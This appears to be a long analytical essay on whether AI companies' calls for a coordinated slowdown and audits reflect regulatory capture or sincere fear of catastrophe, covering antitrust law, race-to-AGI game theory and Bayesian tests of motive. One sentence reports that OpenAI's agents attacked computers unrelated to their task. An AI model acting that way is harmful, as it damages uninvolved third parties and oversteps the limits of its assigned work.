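A company can also use a rule to raise its rivals' costs. Suppose every AI company must pay $20 million a year for audits. Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026 (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The audits would take 0.03% of revenue at a company that size, but 10% at a company with revenue of $200 million. The large company would profit from the rule if the customers it gained from weakened competitors were worth more than $20 million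 a year to it.

Critics made this five-step argument against Amodei's September 2026 call for the leading companies to slow down together and admit embedded evaluators.

1. The leading companies would profit from a slower race. They could cut their spending without fearing that a competitor would overtake them, as The American Conservative argued. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) put Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion.
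2. The rules would hurt weaker competitors more, because the cost of an audit does not fall with the size of the company.
3. Public fear of AI would make the rules popular, as the Baptists' morals did for Sunday closing.
4. The inspectors would be close to the companies they inspect. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. The American Conservative pointed out that one of METR's funders, Open Philanthropy, has a co-founder who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.
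5. The leading companies are therefore asking for the rules in order to profit from them.

Cohere's Aidan Gomez gave historical precedents in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three firms whose bond ratings would count under its rules, and it never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Gomez wrote that there were still only three 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. His example best supports the fourth step, because bond issuers paid the raters and the regulator had protected the raters from competition.

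Sacks accused Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of asking for the suspension of competition law "so you can form a cartel". He argued that the two companies led the field by such a wide margin that they could slow down without anyone's permission if they thought their unreleased models were dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, said it set off "all of my alarm bells" that companies were asking for new regulations and an exemption from competition law at the same time. He called it "moat digging", though he spoke in a personal capacity and did not name Anthropic.

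The critics also have commercial interests. Cohere sells AI to governments and companies that don't want to depend on American labs. When a US government order forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, Cohere received a "huge number" of inquiries, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Cohere would benefit if customers saw its American rivals as a cartel. Jensen Huang, who said that market forces were enough to keep AI development safe, sells the chips that companies buy to develop AI faster. But a commercial interest doesn't make Gomez's cartel charge or Anthropic's warnings false.

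### Who would the rules bind?

Anthropic's June framework would exempt small companies. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer had AI revenue above $500 million or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Kahn reported that Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and less than $1 billion in research and development spending would pay nothing, so the hypothetical audit bill would give Anthropic no advantage over it.

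A revenue threshold can still discourage a small company from growing. If reaching $500 million in revenue brought $20 million in new costs, those costs would equal 4% of the company's revenue in the year it became a serious competitor. The American Conservative compared Anthropic's approach to a 1930s plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for industry associations that would keep prices high. The plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees, so smaller firms would have escaped the rules, but the larger ones could still have used them against customers and each other.

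The rules would also bind Anthropic's large rivals, and Townhall considered Meta the most exposed. Meta made a profit of more than $60 billion in 2025, so audits wouldn't weaken it much. A government power to block dangerous models could matter more, because Meta has released models with public weights, which a developer can't recall. Amodei said he wanted rules to leave room for such models while addressing their specific risks, but how much room they leave would depend on how lawmakers define those risks.

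American rules are harder to apply to Chinese companies. If the rules slowed American companies and Chinese laboratories kept going, Anthropic would lose ground to the cheap open models that it already accuses of copying Claude. Sacks himself objected that China would not adopt the same constraints. If he is right, the rules would be a poor way for Anthropic to protect its profits. In August, Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Leading companies in such a market have a strong reason to want barriers, but a slowdown among three or four of them would mostly help the companies that stayed out.

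### Do the advocates accept audits and liability?

Anthropic's framework would require frontier developers to hire at least one independent evaluator and let it publish a review of their risk reports. It would also let the government block dangerous models and impose fines in proportion to global revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations. Anthropic would pay larger fines than a smaller company, which weakens the claim that it wants only fixed costs it can easily absorb.

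Anthropic's conduct has been less consistent. It committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. In the same month, according to Fladgate, it decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although it had generally given such access for the previous two years. A company can want audits in general and still avoid a particular one, but an outsider can reasonably ask why the company should decide which audits take place.

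The critics have a stronger argument about liability. Townhall noted that Amodei's essay never mentioned product liability, which lets people sue when a product injures them. Liability costs rise with the harm a product does, so they fall most heavily on companies with many users and powerful models. Sacks accused the companies of wanting a regulatory approval process that "supersedes product liability". Anthropic's summary of its framework proposes government fines but doesn't discuss compensation for victims. Omitting liability isn't the same as seeking protection from it. The capture argument would be much weaker if Anthropic supported strict liability as well as audits. But if it sought immunity in exchange for audits, the critics would have strong evidence for their view.

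### Does a company's gain show its motive?

The fifth step of the argument doesn't follow from the other four. A company may benefit from a rule that it would have supported anyway. In Yandle's own example, the Baptists wanted Sunday closing even though bootleggers profited from it. Il Foglio objected that in AI the preacher and the bootlegger are the same company. That makes the motives harder to separate, but it doesn't show that the preaching is insincere. A company that sincerely fears a disaster would also want rules that bind everyone, because its own restraint would do little good if competitors didn't do the same.

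A rule can benefit the public even if companies support it for selfish reasons. Kahn compared AI regulation with the rules for restaurants in San Francisco. Big chains can probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants can, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. His comparison is evidence against the claim that regulation necessarily destroys competition, but it applies less well to AI, where only a handful of companies can afford to build the strongest models.

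The details of a proposal are better evidence of a company's motives than the fact that it would gain. An exemption for small firms and fines that rise with revenue both reduce Anthropic's advantage over smaller firms. Anthropic's framework has both, which counts against the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge. Anthropic might still gain an advantage over Meta and other developers of open models, and it would still save money from a slower race. That saving matters most to a company that is losing money, which Anthropic may no longer be doing. In August Kahn relayed a Bloomberg story, based on unnamed sources, that the company had positive adjusted operating income in its latest quarter. If so, it had less need for a slowdown to cut its losses and would lose more sales if one happened.

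### Where antitrust law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge agreements between competitors under one of two rules. Under the per se rule, some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal without proof that they did any harm. Under the rule of reason, which covers most cases, courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

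Under antitrust law, safety standards and joint research usually come under the rule of reason, but an agreement to build less or more slowly looks like a restriction of output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, contrasted agreements to slow down collectively with agreements to invest in safety research together while each company decides its own timetable. The second kind of agreement is much easier to defend.

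In a 2025 paper, Felstead applied these rules to several kinds of cooperation. For pauses, he used four schemes that researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described in 2023. In each scheme, developers stop work on a type of model after it fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Arrangement | Likely legal treatment in the US |
|---|---|
| Companies test each other's models or share reports of accidents | Probably lawful |
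| Companies agree on a minimum price to pay for safety research | Illegal, whatever their intention |
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a test | Considerable risk of automatic illegality |
| Companies use the same auditor, and all pause when it reports a failure | Risky, but a court might apply the rule of reason |
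| A law requires companies to pause | No breach of antitrust law |

Using an independent auditor doesn't remove the legal problem, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. But Felstead thought that using one with objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits.

Good motives don't make an agreement legal if it falls under the per se rule. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused new court-appointed cases until their fees rose, although they said higher fees would give poor defendants better representation. Holland & Knight cited both cases and thought a safety justification was unlikely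 to protect an agreement that a court regarded purely as a restriction of output.

Courts have practical reasons to be strict. Almost any cartel can offer a public-spirited explanation, judges can't easily tell whether its members believe it, and customers face higher prices or fewer products either way. Under the rule of reason, motives matter somewhat because they can help a court predict what an agreement will do, but courts mostly judge effects. A company can therefore break the law out of sincere concern for safety, or comply while cynically sharing only research that saves it money. This makes a court's ruling on a slowdown weak evidence of why the companies wanted one.

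### Does cooperation need a waiver?

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He didn't think the government had to take part in the companies' discussions, but said it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

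OpenAI disagreed in public within days. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman wrote that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. Lehane said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* noted that those talks seemed to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow down. On Felstead's analysis, both companies could be right, because OpenAI probably doesn't need a waiver to compare test results, while Anthropic might well need one to agree on a limit to the pace of development.

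Some antitrust experts told Reuters that existing law allowed companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, and several cited an official statement letting companies share information on cybersecurity. Felstead agreed that most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge, but he thought uncertainty about the law was enough to deter it. Even on distillation, where companies had a strong commercial reason to share more information, the exchange remained limited because they didn't know what antitrust law allowed, according to Bloomberg's sources.

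Existing antitrust protections don't cover an agreement to slow down. A 1993 law on joint research requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposed an exception for temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers and are open to review. He also wanted the authorities to replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so his hostility to the AI companies' requests in 2026 doesn't come from a general dislike of cooperation between rivals.

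Even a friendly regulator couldn't prevent private lawsuits. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Their lawyers cited Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Stan (*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026) noted that the complaint relied almost entirely on public statements and didn't allege that the safety concerns were fake, which was unnecessary because sincerity is no defence to the per se rule. Asking for permission also gives plaintiffs evidence, so OpenAI had a legal reason to say it didn't need permission, whether or not it believed that.

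By October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A broad exemption would be harder to defend than the narrow one Amodei had described, because companies could use it to save money on development as well as to prevent accidents. Companies could avoid the antitrust problem by persuading Congress to require the slowdown, since complying with a law is not a conspiracy. But they would then be asking the government to regulate their whole industry, the same request that made Sacks and Ferguson suspicious.

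## Can fear of catastrophe make competing companies cooperate?

Most corporate accidents hurt the company responsible far more than its competitors, but extinction would hurt them all equally. A company that fears extinction therefore has as much reason to want its rivals to be careful as to be careful itself.

The heads of three leading laboratories stated this fear publicly on 30 May 2023. In the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and prominent AI scientists declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI also signed. Meta's leaders had not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement contained no commitments, so the signatures show little more than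 that these leaders were willing to state the belief publicly, two months before they made their first joint promises at the White House.

Amodei repeated the warning in January 2026, writing that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, though he also criticised the exaggerated language of some earlier warnings (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The same month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), takes this exchange as its starting point. If the leaders of rival companies all want to slow down together, why don't they?

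### Why companies that fear a catastrophe may still race

In an example with invented numbers, two equally able companies are racing to build a very powerful AI. Winning is worth 100, and each company would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If they go at the same speed, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. A company that goes fast while its rival is careful has a 0.8 chance. Each company that goes fast adds 0.02 to the probability of a catastrophe. The example leaves out any risk that remains when both are careful, since neither company's choice affects it.

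If both are careful, each expects 0.5 × 100 = 50. If only one goes fast, it expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 60, and its rival expects 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0. If both go fast, each expects 50 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 10.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Company goes fast | 60 | 10 |

As in the first collective action example, each company does better by going fast whatever its rival does, and here it expects 10 more. Both therefore race, and each expects 10 instead of 50.

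Fear can make a company hold back on its own, but only if the fear is strong enough. If going fast raises a company's chance of winning a prize worth 100 by 0.3, the expected gain is 30. If it also raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.02, the expected loss is more than 30 only if the company would lose more than 1,500 in a catastrophe. A leader who puts that loss at 1,000 is afraid and wants everyone to slow down, but races anyway. A leader's warnings can therefore be sincere even if the company races.

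Fear of catastrophe makes a joint agreement easier to keep. In a repeated game, the weight a company must put on the next period to show restraint is 0.5 if it would lose 500 in a catastrophe, but only 0.2 if it would lose 1,000.

The result also depends on how the companies' risks combine. In the example, two fast companies are twice as dangerous as one. But if the danger comes only from the most advanced model, a second fast company adds no risk. A company facing a fast rival then expects 50 − 20 = 30 if it goes fast too and 20 − 20 = 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect which choice is better, however large it is. This can happen even if the prize isn't superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about a race between states to build artificial general intelligence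 (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work.

Under that assumption, a company that puts the cost above 1,500 matches its rival, whether the rival is careful or fast. Fear can now lead to either of two stable outcomes, one safe and one dangerous, depending on what the companies expect each other to do.

### Does the number of competitors matter?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled a race to AGI among any number of companies. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the probability of "doom" but delays AGI. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that doom would hurt every company, whichever one caused it.

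When more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger proportion of its own to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of companies, each expects AGI to leave it worse off, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda explained why in a summary from her department, the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A company would suffer from a disaster even if it had dropped out, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The same thing happens in the two-company example if each company loses 1,400 in a catastrophe. If both race, each expects 50 − 56 = −6, but a company that becomes careful while its rival races expects 20 − 28 = −8.

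*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an older, simpler model of why extra competitors can make each company less careful. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

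Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, so the gain is ε·se/µ. The cost is ε/n, because the team's carelessness matters only if the team wins, and it has a 1/n chance of winning. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the level of safety that the teams settle on:

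s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en

With more teams (a larger n), each team's own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster, so each team takes less care. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case where µ = 1, in which ability and safety count equally in deciding which team wins.

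| Probability of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Two teams with no information take no risk once e, which measures how much each team would hate the other to win, falls from 1 to 0.5. A leader's hostility to a particular rival winning can therefore matter as much as the leader's fear of a disaster.

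More competitors don't always mean more risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a solo paper by one of the three economists behind the 2026 model, reaches a result nearly opposite to that model's. In the 2025 paper, the least careful company alone determines the risk, so adding companies doesn't directly add danger. With more rivals, one company's small loosening of its restrictions is also less likely to decide who wins. Risk is highest with exactly two competitors and lowest with a single developer. The two models disagree because their assumptions differ, and nobody has measured which assumptions fit AI companies better.

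Polborn also found that all companies end up equally reckless, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others, and that the company most willing to take risks sets the level. A more cautious company would fall behind without making anyone safer. If the real race works like this, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could all sincerely fear a catastrophe and still achieve nothing as long as one strong competitor doesn't share their fear.

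### Does one company's restraint slow the others?

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals slow down too, and sometimes everyone gains. This can happen when companies can choose any speed, but not in the two-company example, where each company could only be careful or fast.

Let a company's chance of winning equal its share of the two companies' combined speed, and let every unit of speed, from either company, cost each of them 5 in expected losses from a catastrophe. With speeds x and y, the first company expects

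100x/(x + y) − 5(x + y)

and its best speed is √(20y) − y. If both choose freely, each settles on 5. If one binds itself to a speed of 2, the other's best speed falls to about 4.3. Each company's expected loss from a catastrophe drops from 50 to about 32. But the gain goes entirely to the rival, whose payoff rises from 0 to 37, while the company that committed itself still expects 0. Each would rather the other went first.

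A rule that binds every company avoids this problem. Companies may therefore ask for common rules so that they can spend more on safety without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita said that such requests need not be "solely" acts of public-minded restraint. This explanation is an alternative to regulatory capture, and it doesn't require the companies to be generous either.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimated the difference between a shared rule and a one-sided pledge. He simulated three laboratories that start with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to research, they take 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. With the common limit that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months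 and the risk is about 4%. When one laboratory adopts the limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating it himself, and he ran other cases with 25%. The relative results are more informative than the percentages. Even if every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because they would still be racing. Gan noted that the White House Accord provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. In his model it therefore doesn't slow the race, although audits could still make the work safer.

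### When would both sides stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two rivals would each find it in their own interest to pause, and concludes that pausing can be rational. The seven researchers work mainly at KU Leuven in Belgium, but two are also at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the conclusion suits the institute. The paper models rivalry between states, but with some changes the reasoning also applies to companies.

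In Roussel and colleagues' model, each player either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to both, and unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues let it be far worse than losing. W, C, the capability gap between the players and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence determine which of four "worlds" the players end up in. The last column shows results from their formulas with W = 1 and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

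| World | What the players do | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal rivals, C below about 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race | Equal rivals, C between about 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect | Equal rivals, C above about 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader has a 90% chance of winning if both pause, C between about 1 and 3.7 |

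Two equal rivals who think a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good are therefore in the Trust world, where fear alone won't determine what they do. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing (W = 0.7), the boundaries of the Trust world fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Companies may well have a smaller winner's advantage than states at war or close to it, since the second-best AI company can still make money, and this would make restraint easier.

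The model's assumptions favour pausing in other respects. A player that pauses can still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe, so what Roussel and colleagues call a pause is closer to very careful development than to stopping. The 15% is their own judgement, based on surveys in which researchers gave widely varying answers. They acknowledge that they also treat the race as a single round and a state as a single decision-maker.

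In the Trust world, each player needs to know what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* studies two companies that can each stop permanently. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, and both know that they are rational, neither races beyond a fixed limit. When the news is delayed, each company wants both to stop but hopes to stop second. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster because neither gains by stopping while the other continues. Both also race to certain disaster when each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

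In September the same two economists analysed companies that can slow down and speed up again (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). They assumed that safety research advances at a fixed rate, and that danger begins when the most capable model gets ahead of that research and grows with the gap. Their companies care only about profit, which a disaster would end. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is racing. If it is moderate, both racing and pacing are possible. If it is high, only pacing is, because even the leading company would rather wait for safety research to catch up. Enough danger can therefore make selfish companies cooperate without any government. But pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

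Armstrong and colleagues found in their 2013 model that information about rivals was usually harmful. Teams in that model choose their safety levels once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only respond by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy was harmful in their 2026 model, where a company can see a rival speeding up and respond. Openness about capabilities helps when companies can still react to each other, so embedded evaluators could be useful for telling each company whether its rivals are holding back, as well as for checking for accidents.

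### Do companies count the harm to everyone else?

A company can lose at most everything it has, so a disaster that bankrupts it and kills a million people costs it no more, as a business, than one that bankrupts it and kills nobody. The calculations so far include only the companies' own losses, and critics of the industry expect companies to ignore losses to anyone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the competing AI companies as mostly putting off dealing with catastrophic risks until they arrive.

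Markets do little to correct this when the victims are strangers. In the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. Aditya Sinha, an Indian public policy specialist, pointed out in The New Indian Express that the agents had harmed third parties, which customers don't take into account when they choose a supplier. He thought liability was the right instrument but that it works only after the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours compulsory insurance, which would charge companies for the risk beforehand and let insurers demand minimum safeguards. Sinha doubted that anyone could insure a catastrophe on the scale the laboratories fear.

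Company leaders may also care about strangers, though. Suppose that in the two-company example, a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 to the company and 1,000,000 to the rest of the world. The company holds back on its own once it counts the loss as more than 1,500, so besides its own loss it needs to count only slightly more than 1/2,000 of everyone else's. Fudenberg and Koh also noted that companies would find pacing easier if they took any account of losses to society.

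A leader who fears catastrophe but races anyway is therefore harder to defend than it seemed. Selfish fear is consistent with racing, but fear combined with even slight concern for humanity usually isn't, unless the leader holds one of two other beliefs. One is that going fast adds much less than 0.02 to the risk of catastrophe. If it adds 0.005, a catastrophe would have to count for 6,000 before the company held back, although caring about much less than 1% of the harm to the world would still be enough to reach that figure. The other is that holding back wouldn't make the world safer, because somebody else would cause the catastrophe instead.

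### "Someone worse would build it"

Leaders of AI companies rely heavily on the second belief. They argue that if dangerous AI is coming anyway, it is better for careful people to build it. Amodei makes a milder version of this argument, that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them than when it is behind.

The argument is sound under some conditions. Take a careful company whose AI would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a rival whose AI would carry 15%. If the company stays and wins half the time, the overall risk is 10%. If it quits, the rival wins and the risk is 15%. But a second strong competitor makes the first one hurry. If the contest adds 6 percentage points to the risk of both, the total with the careful company in the race is 16%, and it should have stayed out. More generally, staying in reduces the risk only if

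p(r − c) > a

where p is the company's chance of winning, r and c are the risks from its rival's AI and its own, and a is the risk that its presence adds by speeding everyone up. A company that persuades its rivals to adopt better safety practices lowers a, and may even make it negative.

Outsiders can't observe any of these quantities well, and the company judging them has an interest in the answer. Every competitor can make the same argument about the others. If two companies each race because they think they are the more careful one, at least one is wrong. The argument also sets no limit on risk. If a rival's AI would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe and the company's participation didn't speed anything up, the company could justify building one with a 14% risk.

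The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, is an example of this reasoning. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. But he agreed to go on if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Polborn, who tells the story, calls that precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Nazi Germany was also less committed to building a bomb than the physicists thought. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, worries about an uncontrolled chain reaction contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue one.

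Even if someone worse would otherwise build the technology, that is a poor reason to oppose a limit that would bind the worse company too. The argument also justifies keeping up with a rival more than pulling further ahead. This gives force to Sacks's objection that Anthropic and OpenAI were far enough in front to slow down without asking anyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a company with a clear lead pauses when the danger is high enough, until safety research or its rival catches up. The argument is strongest for a company that is level with a reckless competitor and that supports rules for both.

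### Fear of China

When American companies talk about someone worse building AI first, they most often mean China. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes him and disputes the argument that "if we don't build it, they will". A company whose leaders fear both a catastrophe and a Chinese victory has reasons both to cooperate and to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

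In the models, this second fear raises the winner's advantage or the enmity, and either change makes restraint less likely. Sinha quoted Donald Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" and observed that it corresponds to the maximum winner's advantage in the Leuven model, which leaves the least room for agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argued that racing undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. Much of that research tests whether a model is too dangerous to develop further. Such tests are of little use if competitive pressure means no company will stop when a model fails. Racing also gives researchers less time with each generation of models before the next one arrives. Dung is one of the seven researchers behind the Leuven model, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

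Anthropic combines the two fears in its public positions. The essay that accompanied its June 2026 audit proposals portrayed AI as a strategic weapon of states, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei's September call for a slowdown also asked the government to widen the country's lead over China through chip export controls and measures against distillation. Sinha described the call as a "Subversion document" because it assumes that the laggard will keep racing and tries to stop it from catching up. He argued that Subversion ends in the model when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its supply of chips doesn't make it more afraid.

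He is right about the laggard's motives, but a wider lead still lowers the risk. With the same settings as before, a laggard with a 10% chance of winning if both sides pause has a 33% chance if it alone races. Its AI would fail catastrophically 15% of the time, so the total risk is about 5%. If export controls cut its chance under a mutual pause from 10% to 1%, racing alone gives it only a 4% chance of winning, and the risk falls below 1%. The laggard also becomes slightly harder to persuade, because the loss from a catastrophe would have to be about 4.1, up from 3.7, before it agreed to pause. A wider lead would give American companies more time to slow down, but Chinese laboratories slightly less reason to do the same.

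## What evidence would tell these motives apart?

Statements of concern are poor evidence of why a company cooperates. Leaders who fear a catastrophe may race anyway, and others may call for a slowdown because it is profitable. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that the technology investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere in his September essay, and also that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Both could be true, and the essay alone can't show which reason mattered more to Amodei.

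### Why a public pledge proves little

Joint statements, forums and published safety policies don't distinguish these motives, because companies produce them whether they want to be trusted, want milder laws or weaker rivals, or have leaders who fear extinction. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) teaches intelligence officers to set aside evidence that fits every explanation. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

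Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point exact. For each motive, multiply its starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that motive were the main one. Then divide by the sum of these products for all the motives:

P(motive | evidence) = P(motive) × P(evidence | motive) ÷ sum of the same product over all motives

The numbers below are invented. They assume that each motive is equally likely to be a company's main one before any evidence comes in.

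| | Reputation | Commercial | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a public pledge under this motive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability after seeing the pledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Chance of an unpublicised, expensive delay under this motive | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Probability after seeing the delay instead | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

If the three motives start out equally likely, the pledge raises the probability of fear of catastrophe only from 0.33 to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.35. A delay is stronger evidence. It is unlikely under any motive, but it is six times as likely under fear of catastrophe as under either of the others, and Bayes' rule depends on that ratio.

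More pledges do little to tell the motives apart. Even if a company made ten and each counted as separate evidence, reputation and fear of catastrophe would still be equally likely, at 0.43 each, with commercial interest at 0.13. Pledges aren't separate evidence anyway, since one meeting at the White House can produce a dozen signatures.

The conclusion also depends on starting beliefs. A sceptic who starts with a 10% chance that fear of catastrophe is the motive, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, would raise that chance to 40% on learning of the delay but only to about 11% on learning of the pledge. Olson found that many critics distrust both the companies and the safety organisations close to them, so companies can't expect to persuade those critics with another statement.

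Heuer also advised analysts to notice missing evidence. In the example, if a company never delays anything, the chance that it is acting mainly from fear falls from 33% to 27%. The drop is small because even a company acting mainly from fear would usually not delay anything. It would be smaller still if outsiders probably wouldn't have heard of a delay.

### Six tests

Some kinds of conduct are much likelier under one motive than under the others. The table gives what each motive predicts on six tests.

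| Test | Reputation motive | Commercial motive | Catastrophic-risk motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost: did the company give up something that rivals could take? | Yes, if the sacrifice earns enough trust | Only if it expects to earn the money back | Yes, if the sacrifice lowers the danger |
| Visibility: does its conduct hold where outsiders can't see? | No | Only where care pays for itself | Yes |
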